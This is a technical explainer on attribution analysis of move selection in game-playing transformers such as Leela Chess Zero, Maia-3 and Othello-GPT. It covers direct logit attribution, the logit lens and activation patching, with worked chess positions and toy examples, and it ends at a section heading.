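# Attribution analysis of move selection in game-playing transformers

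## How a game-playing transformer arrives at a move, and what it means for a feature to cause it

Attribution analysis explains a single output of a neural network by calculating how much each of the network's internal parts contributed to it. Here the output is a move in chess or Othello, and the networks are transformers, the type behind current language models. Such a network receives a position (or the list of moves that led to it) and returns a score for every move. A classical chess engine searches millions of continuations before it plays, but a transformer used on its own makes one pass through its layers, so any reasons for its move lie in that pass.

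Much of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose recent networks are transformers. In tournaments Leela combines its network with a tree search, but the attribution studies examine the network alone. It still plays too well for its moves to be luck, so there is something to explain. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a rating above 2600 in fast online games for a bot that ran a Leela network without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer Leela network, BT4. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) studies the same network but uses "master" instead of "grandmaster", because the ratings come from online blitz and engine pools, and the only recorded match outside those is five games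 against a player rated about 2100.

### From the board to a move

Take a position from Lin and colleagues. White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a pawn on h7, a knight on g7 and a rook on f7. White can checkmate at once with Qxh7+, queen takes pawn. BT4 gives that move a probability of 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to the pawn capture fxg7+ and 26.1% to another queen capture, Qxd7, so its first choice misses a mate in one. (This is rare. BT4 solved 99.6% of the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles that Lin and colleagues tried.)

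The input consists of 64 tokens, one per square. A token is the unit a transformer processes, roughly a word in a language model. Each token starts as a list of numbers. Twelve of these numbers mark the piece on the square, one for each of the six piece types on each side. In the closely related networks of *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), the list has 112 entries because it also covers the seven previous positions, castling rights and a few counters. A linear map turns the list into a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in BT4. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each square to which all later parts of the network add their output.

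BT4 has 15 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice. First comes attention, which moves information between squares. Each of the 32 attention heads in a layer computes a score for every pair of squares $i$ and $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(h_i W^Q)(h_j W^K)^T}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at square $i$, the $W$ matrices hold learned weights, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being multiplied, and $b_{ij}$ accounts for the geometry of the board. A softmax turns the scores for square $i$ into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head then computes the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j W^V$, and a final linear map writes the result into square $i$. For example, if a bishop on d3 is aimed at h7, a head can carry that fact from the vector at d3 to the vector at h7.

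The geometric term matters more in chess than in language because distance on the board is a poor guide to which squares affect each other. A bishop on a1, for example, can reach the far corner h8 in one move if the diagonal is clear. Leela computes the term from the whole board with a module called smolgen. Maia-3, a chess network from the University of Toronto, uses a module called Geometric Attention Bias for the same purpose. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares the two halves of the score in Maia-3. For a fixed square and head, the geometric half stays similar from one position to the next (an average correlation of 0.77), but it differs almost completely between squares of the same position (0.005). The other half varies more between positions (0.23) and is similar across squares of the same position (0.82). This suggests that the geometric half mostly encodes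 how squares relate, while the other half mostly encodes the state of the particular game.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) runs after attention and processes each square separately. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the square's vector, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, to the stream. This lets the MLP represent a conjunction such as "my bishop covers this square and the enemy rook does not" as a single number. Leela rescales the stream itself after each addition, whereas most modern transformers rescale only the copy that a layer reads. Leela's final vector is therefore not quite a plain sum of the components' outputs.

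The policy head computes one logit per move, and for each move it uses only two of the 64 final vectors: the one at the square the piece leaves and the one at the square where it lands. For Qxh7+ these are h3 and h7. Anything that the bishop on d3 contributes to the score of Qxh7+ must have reached one of those two squares by the last layer. Leela then sets the logits of illegal moves to minus infinity, and a softmax turns the remaining logits $z$ into probabilities:

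$$p_m = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

In the example the three leading logits are 2.26, 2.04 and 1.95, which gives the percentages above.

| Network | Tokens | Layers × heads | Vector length | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela T82 (in Jenner and colleagues) | 64 squares | 15 × 24 | 768 | Search results of an earlier network |
| Leela BT4 | 64 squares | 15 × 32 | 1,024 | Share of search visits per move |
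| Maia-3, largest version | 64 squares | 8 × 32 | 1,024 | Move that a human played |
| Othello-GPT | Past moves | 8 × 8 | 512 | Next move of a random legal game |

Unlike the other models, Othello-GPT (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*) is built like a small language model. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc, and its input is the game so far as a list of these tokens, without the board. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, and a linear map turns the final vector at the last token into 60 logits. Othello-GPT's features are located at points in the game, not on board squares like Leela's.

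Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess transformer of another design to play without search. According to Monroe and colleagues, it uses 77 tokens (the squares plus other facts about the position) and chooses its move by value, meaning that it evaluates every legal move and plays the one with the best predicted result. Explaining its move requires comparing perhaps 20 separate evaluations, whereas Leela's policy head produces all the scores in one pass.

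### What the scores are scores of

A high logit means whatever the training target made it mean, and the targets differ a lot.

Leela's networks learn from Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that plays out many lines from a position and returns most often to the moves that look promising. The target $\pi(m)$ is the share of visits that move $m$ received. Monroe and Chalmers give the training loss as $-\sum_m \pi(m)\log\hat\pi(m)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the network's distribution. The loss is smallest when the two distributions agree. Strictly speaking, a high logit therefore predicts that a search would visit the move many times, usually because the move is strong. But Miłosz and colleagues call visit counts a noisy proxy for the move that wins most often when the network plays without a search. They also point out that the search keeps visiting every move that started with appreciable probability,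 so good second choices necessarily retain some probability.

Maia-3 is trained to predict the moves people play in blitz games on the server Lichess, and its input includes both players' ratings. The largest version predicts the human's move correctly in 57.1% of test positions. Because people blunder, a feature that raises the score of a blunder may be working correctly. Earlier positions can also be part of the cause of a move. Without the seven previous positions, the accuracy of the version with 5 million parameters falls from 55.4% to 54.0%. The model's win, draw and loss figures are also forecasts of how human games end and should not be treated as engine evaluations, according to the documentation of CSSLab's *Maia-3*.

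Li and colleagues trained the main version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top-scoring move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy and 5.17% for a version trained on championship games. Memorization doesn't explain the low error rate, because a copy trained only on games that didn't open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an illegal top-scoring move in only 0.02% of test cases.

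Explaining why a model chose a move means explaining something different in each model. In Leela, it is mostly the move's quality, though quirks of the search also play a part. In Maia-3, it is human habit, and in Othello-GPT, it is legality. Othello-GPT's ranking of legal tiles doesn't show which are better moves, and an attribution that explains the score gap between two legal tiles may well be explaining an accident of training. Legality hardly matters when explaining Leela's policy output, because the mask removes illegal moves before the softmax.

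### What counts as a cause

Looking inside the network is not enough to show what causes a move. Monroe and Chalmers found that most attention heads in their largest model attend to squares one bishop's, knight's, rook's or king's move away, and that these heads keep doing so after that piece has left the board. A head can therefore show a clear bishop pattern when there are no bishops on the board, and that pattern may have no effect on the move.

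An attribution is a number that states how much a component or a feature contributed to a chosen output. A component is a part that one can single out, such as a head, a neuron or a layer. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (or a unit of a learned dictionary) that stands for some property, for example "own pawn on this square". What gives the number a causal meaning is an intervention: run the network on a position, change one internal activation by hand, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If $y$ is the target, $c$ the activation and $c'$ its replacement, the total effect of $c$ in that position is

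$$\text{total effect} = y(c) - y(c \leftarrow c')$$

A positive value means the activation supported the move. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the value from another position. Each makes a different comparison, so the results can differ.

A component can affect the move directly, through what it sends to the policy head along the residual stream, or indirectly, through later components. To measure the direct effect, one changes only what the policy head receives from the component and holds all later attention heads and neurons at their original outputs. To measure the indirect effect, one gives the later components the changed value but keeps the component's own contribution to the policy head as it was. The two effects add up to the total effect in a linear network, but they may not in a real transformer, because softmax, neurons and rescaling are all nonlinear. In Leela, for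 example, the policy head reads only h3 and h7 for Qxh7+, so a component that writes only to d3 has no direct effect on that move and can affect it only through later attention.

Papers use these terms differently. Lin and colleagues subtract a feature from the stream, rerun the later layers and record the change in the move's probability. They call this change an indirect effect, a term they take from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The term fits when the input is treated as the cause, because the feature stands between the board and the move. By the definition above, though, the change is the feature's total effect, because it includes the feature's direct route to the move.

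Changing the board is also an experiment, but a coarser one. In one of Monroe and Chalmers's positions, Black can trap a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4, and their network gives the push a probability of 37%. Removing White's pawn from b2 spoils the trap, and the push falls to 4.76% while a rook move becomes the most likely choice. The output therefore depends on the b2 pawn, but the experiment doesn't show which parts of the network carry that dependence, because a different board changes activations throughout.

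Lin and colleagues did both experiments on the position with the missed mate. Deleting White's g2 pawn raises Qxh7+ from 28.8% to 91.7%. Keeping the pawn but zeroing one feature, which marks an own pawn on g2, raises the move to 90.6%, so that single feature accounts for nearly the whole effect. The similarity between the two results is not very surprising, because the feature is in the first layer and is close to a copy of the input, so zeroing it is not very different from hiding the pawn.

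A component is *necessary* for a move in a given position if removing it makes the network prefer another move, or lowers the move's score by some stated amount. It is *sufficient* if inserting it makes the network choose the move when it would otherwise have preferred another. Jenner and colleagues test for necessity. They replace an activation with its value from a slightly altered position, and if Leela's output changes a lot, they conclude that the activation held necessary information that differs between the two positions.

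A small drop after removing a feature is harder to interpret than a large one. Lin and colleagues found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry the bishop's control of h7, and they report that removing any one such feature only weakly affects the output. A tester who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the bishop doesn't matter to a mate that depends on it.

### A toy case

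Suppose there are 1,000 positions and two features, A and B, each either active (1) or inactive (0). A is active in 500 positions. B is active in 450 of those and in 50 of the others. The network computes the move's logit as 3A, and A does not depend on B.

| Active features | Positions | Move logit | Logit without B | Logit without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 450 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A only | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
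| B only | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature is active half the time, so each has a variance of 0.25. They are active together in 45% of positions, where independent features would coincide in 25%, so their covariance is 0.20 and their correlation 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The logit is just A times three, so B correlates with the logit at 0.8 as well. Someone who only watched the network would find B impressive. It tells whether the logit is 3 or 0 in 900 positions out of 1,000, and the average logit is 2.7 when B is active and 0.3 when it isn't. Yet removing B changes no logit anywhere. Removing A costs 3 wherever A is active and nothing elsewhere. (Averaged over all 1,000 positions A's effect is 1.5, a value that holds in none of them.)

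Real positions contain many pairs like this, since pieces that work together tend to stand together. Li and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads the board from Othello-GPT's activations. Because of the same worry, they also edited those activations and checked how the predicted moves changed.

Small changes to the formula separate the other concepts. If the logit is 2A + E, where E is a later neuron that copies A, then A's total effect is still 3, of which 2 is direct and 1 is indirect. A method that measures only direct contributions will attribute the indirect part to E. If the logit is 3 × max(A, D), where D is a second feature that does the same job, then A is sufficient but not necessary: it can produce the full 3 alone, but removing it changes nothing when D is also active. If the logit is 3 × A × D, each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing either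 one when both are active lowers the logit by 3, so their effects add up to 6 even though the logit is 3, because individual effects are not shares of a whole unless the network is additive.

### Choosing the target

This does not settle what $y$ should be. The five common choices can make the same intervention look very different. The following figures come from Lin and colleagues' ablation of the g2-pawn feature; the differences and log-odds are calculated from their logits and probabilities.

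| Target for Qxh7+ | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.04 | 3.53 | +1.49 |
| Logit difference against fxg7+ | −0.22 | 4.32 | +4.54 |
| Logit difference against Qxd7 | 0.09 | 5.77 | +5.68 |
| Log-odds | −0.9 | 2.3 | +3.2 |
| Probability | 28.8% | 90.6% | +61.8 points |
| Top move | fxg7+ | Qxh7+ | Changed |

A move's plain logit is the easiest target to split into contributions, but it leaves out the competing moves. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so an intervention that lowers every legal move's logit by 2 lowers the target by 2 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the table, the logit change instead understates the effect. If the logit of Qxh7+ had risen by 1.49 with all others fixed, the move's probability would have reached about 64%. The rest of the increase, to 90.6%, came from the two rival moves, whose logits fell sharply.

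A logit difference between a move and a specific rival cancels any shift that both moves share, but the result depends on the rival. It is 4.54 against fxg7+ and 5.68 against the other rival. About two thirds of the 4.54 comes from a fall in the logit of fxg7+ and only one third from a rise in the logit of the mating move, a split that can't be recovered from the difference alone. A third move can also overtake both without affecting the difference.

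Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, set the move against all its rivals at once. From the softmax formula it follows that

$$\ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = z_m - \ln\sum_{k \neq m} e^{z_k}$$

which is the move's logit minus a kind of soft maximum over the other moves. This covers the whole field and loses track of which rival gained. Log-odds also give little sense of practical weight. Jenner and colleagues report an average fall of 1.88 when they replace the layer-10 activation on one important square. For a move at 50%, the log-odds start at 0 and end at −1.88, and $1/(1+e^{1.88}) = 0.13$, so the probability falls to 13%. The same fall takes a move from 90% to 58%, and from 99.9% to 99.3%.

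Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50%, so the usual illustration, a fall from 50% to 13%, is the most dramatic one available for their data. Where Leela began at 90%, the same fall of 1.88 in log odds leaves the correct move as its first choice. The effect on the computation is still large, but it need not change the move.

Probability is the easiest target to interpret, and Lin and colleagues use it throughout. Because it flattens out near 0 and 1, a component that matters equally in a confident position and a doubtful one will look much less important in the confident one. Lin and colleagues concentrate on moves with a probability above 25%, where noise interferes less.

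The simplest test is whether the top move changes, but it discards the most information. Miłosz and colleagues found that when BT4 fails a puzzle, the solution ranks second in 71% of cases. A component that lifts the winning move from fifth place to second has no effect by this measure, while a trivial one can appear decisive if it tips a near tie. In the position above, for example, fxg7+ led the mate by only 0.22. The measure also assumes that the program always plays its highest-scoring move. CSSLab's Maia-3 does so only when its temperature is set to 0. At other settings it samples from the distribution, so the probabilities of lower-ranked moves also matter.

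For Leela, log-odds or a logit difference seems the best main target, with any change in the top move reported beside it so that readers can tell whether the network would have played differently. The case for probability is stronger with Maia-3, which estimates how often players of a given rating choose a move. A drop from 30% to 20% is therefore meaningful even if the top move stays the same. For Othello-GPT, the natural comparison is between the logits of legal and illegal tiles.

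## Reading a move's score off individual heads and neurons

Direct logit attribution is the method that takes the least compute to find which components produced a move's score. The residual stream is a running total, so the final vector is the sum of everything that heads and neurons have added to it. If the network computes the move's logit from that vector with a linear map, the logit is the sum of each component's contribution. Calculating these contributions takes one ordinary run of the network and no interventions. The method applies almost directly to Othello-GPT, but Leela's policy head makes it considerably more complicated.

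### One term per component

Write $c_0$ for the vector that Othello-GPT's last token starts with, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the outputs that heads and MLPs add to it, and $u_m$ for the weights with which the final linear map reads off tile $m$. Leaving normalization aside for a moment,

$$h = \sum_i c_i, \qquad z_m = u_m \cdot h = \sum_i u_m \cdot c_i$$

The term $u_m \cdot c_i$ is component $i$'s direct contribution to the logit. An MLP's output is a sum over neurons, and a neuron with activation $a$ and output direction $w$ contributes $a\,(u_m \cdot w)$. One can calculate $u_m \cdot w$ from the weights alone to tell whether the neuron's activation raises or lowers a tile's logit. A head's output is a weighted sum over the moves so far, so its contribution splits into one term for each of those moves.

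Normalization complicates this. Before the readout, the network applies

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $h$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ both distribute over a sum, and $\beta$ only adds a constant. The trouble is $\sigma$, which depends on all components together. The usual remedy is to record $\sigma$ during the run and then treat it as a fixed number. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for Othello-GPT, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) still does it for a newer set of small transformers.

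With $\sigma$ fixed, the terms add up to the logit that the network produced. A component's term may not equal the change in the logit from removing that component, because removal also changes $\sigma$. Suppose a simplified normalization only divides a vector by its length, the logit is the first entry of the result, and the two components are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), with length 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6, and the component (0, 4) gets an attribution of zero. Without that component, the vector is (3, 0), its length is 3, and the logit is 1. The component therefore lowers the logit by 0.4, even though it writes nothing in the direction that the readout uses.

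Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model about the same size as the Leela network T82. For every attention head, they compared the fixed-scale attribution with the true direct effect, which they got by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalizing again. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned the model to work without normalization, which made its predictions slightly worse, and the discrepancy fell to exactly zero. In a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization, the discrepancy was 58%.

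Despite an error of half the effect, fixed-scale attribution is probably good enough for finding the large contributors, at least when they write strongly in the direction of the readout. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that the two measurements differed only in magnitude for the most important neurons of one MLP. Changing $\sigma$ scales all the logits by the same factor (apart from the constant from $\beta$), so it mostly affects how confident the output is and rarely which move comes first. Fixed-scale attribution is still a poor basis for a claim such as "this head supplied 30% of the score".

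Leela has more of this to deal with, because it normalizes the stream itself twice per layer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, write out the steps for T82:

$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}), \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h'_\ell + \text{MLP output})$$

The constant $\alpha$ is about 2.34 and keeps training stable. A head's output in the first of the 15 layers passes through 30 normalizations before it reaches the policy head, and each one divides it by a new $\sigma$ and multiplies it by a new $\gamma$. The final vector is still a sum with one term per component, but each term is scaled by the factors from all the later normalizations. Holding the 30 values of $\sigma$ fixed makes the sum usable for attribution. It is unclear how much error this introduces in Leela, and the GPT-2 figure may well be too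 optimistic because it comes from fixing a single $\sigma$.

### A product of two squares

Othello-GPT has one final vector to read, whereas Leela multiplies two for every move. In the simplest form of the policy head, one linear map turns the final vector at source square $s$ into $q_s$, another turns the final vector at target square $t$ into $k_t$, and the logit is

$$z_{s \to t} = \frac{q_s \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \sum_j q_s^{(i)} \cdot k_t^{(j)}$$

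where $q_s^{(i)}$ is the part of $q_s$ that comes from component $i$, and likewise for $k_t^{(j)}$. The logit no longer has one term per component. It has one per pair of components. Counting the input, the heads and whole MLPs, BT4 has 496 components and therefore 246,016 pairs for every move.

Two components are enough to show the problem. Suppose their products, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are these:

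| | Component 1 at the target | Component 2 at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 at the source | 2 | 1 |
| Component 2 at the source | 1 | 3 |

The logit is 7. Removing component 1 from both squares leaves 3, which lowers the logit by 4. Removing component 2 from both squares leaves 2, which lowers it by 5. These drops sum to 9, which is 2 more than the logit itself, because each removal eliminates both cross terms and the sum counts them twice.

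If the numbers have to add up to the logit, one can divide each cross term equally between the two components involved. Component 1 then gets 2 + 1 = 3 and component 2 gets 3 + 1 = 4. These shares are a convention, and neither equals the effect of removing the component. Removal effects are the numbers to report when the question is how much the move depends on a component, and shares are better for showing how the score is made up. One can also keep the target's vector whole and split only the source's, which makes the logit an exact sum over what components wrote to the source square (3 and 4 here, since the table happens to be symmetric).

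The cross terms are useful, though, because they can show interactions between heads that a list with one number per head can't. For the mating move Qxh7+, one head might write to h3 that the queen is free to leave, and another might write to h7 that a friendly bishop covers the square. A large product between the two would mean that each piece of information counts for the move only when the other is present.

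Comparing two moves simplifies the attribution only if they share a square. Qxh7+ and Qxd7 both start from h3, so the difference between their logits is $q_{h3} \cdot (k_{h7} - k_{d7})/\sqrt{d}$. If the vector at h3 is held fixed, this difference is linear in what components wrote to h7 and d7. The pawn capture fxg7+, the network's first choice, starts from f6 and lands on g7, so comparing it with either queen capture involves four squares and two separate products.

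According to Monroe and Chalmers, the policy head also applies a dense layer to each square's vector before making the source and target projections. Sandmann and colleagues report the same for T82 and specify that this layer uses Mish, a smooth nonlinear function. The components' contributions therefore stop adding up even before the two projections are multiplied. If two components each add 1 to the same entry, Mish turns the total of 2 into 1.94. Removing either one leaves 0.87, a drop of about 1.1, so the two drops sum to about 2.2 rather than 1.94. Pawn promotions need further terms, which in Monroe and Chalmers's network are additive bonuses for each promotion piece, computed from the target square alone.

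Some published descriptions don't include the dense layer. Monroe and colleagues describe the projections for Maia-3 as coming straight from the encoder's output, and Miłosz and colleagues mention only the multiplication for BT4. Checking the particular network's code would be sensible before trusting a decomposition into pairs.

Measuring each component's direct effect by intervention avoids these problems, although the effects may not add up to the move's score. The method involves no approximation and takes little compute, because only the normalizations and the policy head have to run again.

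### The logit lens

Direct attribution splits the final vector into contributions from individual components. The logit lens instead takes the running total at some layer and passes it through the readout as if the network ended there. In a network that normalizes only the copies of the stream that its layers read, this means applying the final normalization to the stream after layer $\ell$ and computing the logits. Setting the output of every later head and MLP to zero would give the same logits. The change in logits from one layer to the next only roughly matches that layer's direct contribution, because $\sigma$ changes too.

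Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, use the name "direct logit attribution" for what is really the lens. Their network is a 12-layer language model that reads chess games as text and picks a move in two passes, one for the source square and one for the target square. Each pass ends in an ordinary linear readout, so the problem of the two-sided product doesn't arise. Over the opening moves of 1,000 games, the median cosine similarity between the lens at layer 9 and the final output was 92%. They conclude that much of the computation is complete by then. This seems a bit strong, because most of the 77 possible tokens are hopeless in any given position, and two sets of scores can match closely on those tokens but differ on the best move. The paper's own ranking measure supports this doubt, since the top choice typically emerged only in the last three layers.

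Applying the lens to Leela takes more care, because a vector from layer 6 has not been through the later normalizations that the policy head's input always goes through. To read layer $k$, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the later normalizations with their learned scales $\gamma$. They recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the shortened sum and drop the constants $\beta$, because they count a constant added after layer $k$ as a contribution from a later layer. Keeping the constants makes little difference, changing the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Finally, all 64 vectors go through the unchanged policy head.

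To see whether the intermediate readings mean anything, they had the layers play chess against each other. With every layer always playing its top move, the ratings came out as follows (layers count from 0):

| State read by the lens | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

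Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until about layer 10, and then climbs steeply. In one mate-in-two puzzle, for example, the lens ranks queen moves highest at the input, greedy captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice only at the end. The ranking of moves in the middle layers is almost uncorrelated with the final ranking. In some puzzles, the right move ranks first in a middle layer, but the model's final output is a different move.

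The late jump fits with the size of the last layer's MLP output, which is far larger than that of the earlier MLPs and so probably accounts for a good part of the policy head's input. The last layer is therefore likely to come near the top when Leela's components are ranked by direct contribution, but a high rank doesn't mean that the last layer computed the move.

A poor reading from the lens is hard to interpret because the layer may already contain the information in a form the policy head can't use yet. One response is to train a small translator for each layer, as the "tuned lens" does for language models. But Sandmann and colleagues point out that such translators learn to reproduce the final output, so they tend to hide cases where a middle layer favors a different move. The untrained lens seems preferable for attribution because it adds no parameters, so any disagreement it shows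 between a middle layer and the final output comes from the network.

### Neurons that detect a legal move and lower its score

The most detailed neuron-level results come from 2024 work on Othello-GPT. A move in Othello is legal if it encloses a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. To test whether single MLP neurons detect these patterns, researchers counted a neuron as active when its activation passed a threshold, then graded it on 60,000 board states with the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often a pattern is present when the neuron is active) and recall (how often the neuron is active when a pattern is present), and a perfect score is 1.

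The researchers found 610 neurons that each matched, with an F1 above 0.99, a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Those in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of all patterns. The researchers then ablated the neurons (removed their output) one at a time in games where one of the neuron's patterns was on the board. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other squares. In layer 7, the last layer, it raised the move's probability by 15% on average.

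The neurons in layer 7 detect that a move is legal and then lower its score. Their output directions are consistent with this, since almost all of them have a direct attribution below −0.8 to the move's logit. The researchers have a plausible explanation for this surprising behavior. Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, so its ideal output gives every legal move the same probability. If the earlier layers raise the scores of some legal moves too much, the last layer can reduce the error by lowering them.

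A neuron can reliably detect that a move is legal and still lower the move's score, as the layer 7 neurons do. Direct attribution gets the sign of their effect right, whereas treating every such detector as a cause of the high score would get it wrong. The small figure for layers 3 to 6 also shows that a nearly perfect detector can be almost dispensable. Other neurons may cover the same patterns, and the layer 7 neurons may suppress the move less when the earlier neurons no longer raise its score.

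Direct attribution can also explain an internal quantity if it has a linear readout. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* uses a probe direction for "C4 is mine", where "mine" refers to the player about to move and "theirs" to the player who just moved. In one game, the readout for C4 doesn't clearly indicate either player after layer 0, but correctly indicates "theirs" after layer 1. Splitting the vector shows that layer 1's MLP contributed −0.77 along the "mine" direction, compared with +0.19 from the layer's attention and −0.07 from everything earlier. Much of the −0.77 comes from one neuron, L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1).

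Tracing its inputs back leads to a rule. If the last move was A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, L1N421 fires and marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The check on B4 works by a double negative:

1. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three heads in layer 0 send a strong negative signal to another neuron, L0N377, which then stays silent.
2. If B4 has not appeared, L0N377 fires and suppresses L1N421, overriding the signal from A4.

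The three heads have nearly the same attention patterns from game to game but carry different content, so pictures of their attention would not have shown this difference.

The rule is only approximate. In 13 of the 50 games examined, playing A4 did not turn both B4 and C4 into "theirs". In six of these, a square was empty and L1N421 correctly did not fire. In the other seven, a square belonged to the player about to move, but the neuron fired anyway and pushed the board representation the wrong way. Later layers corrected this error by layer 4. Even in the game where the trace began, the rule accounts for only 20–25% of the shift on C4. The trace is also based only on weights and activations, and L1N421 was not ablated to confirm it.

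Findings like these led to the "bag of heuristics" hypothesis, which holds that Othello-GPT updates the board by adding up many local rules, each right most of the time, rather than by following a single compact procedure. One piece of evidence is that squares on the internal board shift toward one color and back again between layers 0 and 4. The researchers offered the hypothesis as their best guess and did not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

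A later experiment tested a version of the idea more strictly. It defined a family of flipping rules (which disc anchors the line, in which direction, how many discs flip) and matched neurons to the rules by their average activations over 10,000 games. It then ablated every neuron in a layer except those whose rule applied to the current move. If the neurons implemented these rules, the remaining ones should have been enough to flip the right discs. Keeping them worked no better than ablating all the neurons, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons untouched. Yet in both of the examples picked at random beforehand, direct attribution had traced the flip to a single, sensible-looking neuron. The experiment covered one family of rules and may contain a programming error, so it is only mild evidence against the hypothesis, but it gives a clearer reason not to generalize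 from a few attractive traces.

### Contributions that take a detour

Direct attribution mainly misses effects that reach the move through later components. L1N421 matters because later neurons use the board representation it helps compute, so it could be just as important even if its direct term in a tile's logit were close to zero. In Leela, direct attribution misses even more, because for any one move it ignores whatever a head writes to the 62 squares other than the move's start and end squares.

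Another Othello-GPT experiment shows how much can travel by such indirect routes. It cut the direct route from layers 1–6 to the end of the network. The last MLP received only the state after layer 0 plus the output of layer 7's attention, so the middle layers could influence the move only through that attention. Over 1,024 games, the share of top moves that were illegal rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, which is about nine times as many errors but still very few. The F1 score for the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961. Most of the pattern neurons that promote legal moves are in the middle layers, so direct attribution ranks them by their effect along a route that Othello-GPT hardly needs for picking a legal move.

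## Replacing activations to measure their effect on the move

Activation patching measures a component's total effect on a move, including the indirect effect that direct attribution misses. It replaces one activation with its value from another position, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the move's score changes. Each activation tested requires a separate run.

### A single patch

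Jenner and colleagues explain the method with a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third.

Suppose the question is how much the vector at h4 matters for the knight move once layer 10 has finished. The steps are:

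1. Take the puzzle as the clean position, and choose a corrupted position in which a small change makes the knight move bad. In this example the two boards differ on h6, which is on the same file as h4.
2. Run the network on the corrupted position and cache (save) its activations.
3. Run it on the clean position and record the log-odds of the knight move.
4. Run it on the clean position again, but after layer 10 overwrite the vector at h4 with the cached one. Leave the other 63 vectors alone.
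5. Let layers 11 to 14 and the policy head finish as usual.
6. Record the log-odds again. The fall is the effect of the patch.

A full map of one puzzle covers every square after every layer, which takes 64 × 15 = 960 patched runs, or 21.6 million for 22,500 puzzles. This is feasible for a network of Leela's size. Jenner and colleagues needed about a day on a fast graphics card for all their experiments. Finer sweeps require more runs, which is a reason to estimate effects with gradients instead.

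The vector at h4 contains the information the network has stored there by layer 10. If the network has already copied some of this information to other squares, patching h4 leaves those copies unchanged. The patch therefore has a large effect only if the vector differs between the two boards in a way that affects the move and later layers still need to read it from h4.

The map is predictable at both ends of the network. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only on the changed squares, so patching those squares turns the clean run into the corrupted one. After the last layer, the policy head reads only a move's start and landing squares, so a patch anywhere else can affect the move's log-odds only by changing the logits of other moves. Cruz (2025) repeated the experiment in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and observed this in the last layer,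 where squares outside the main line suddenly have a noticeable effect. The square responsible is usually the landing square of the network's top move on the corrupted board.

Patching detects only what differs between the two positions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a language model completing "Angela Merkel is the leader of". If the corrupted sentence is about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that deal with the person. It misses those that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both sentences. In the chess puzzle, a change on h6 won't reveal a component that does the same thing on both boards, even if the mate depends on that component.

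### What to put in an activation's place

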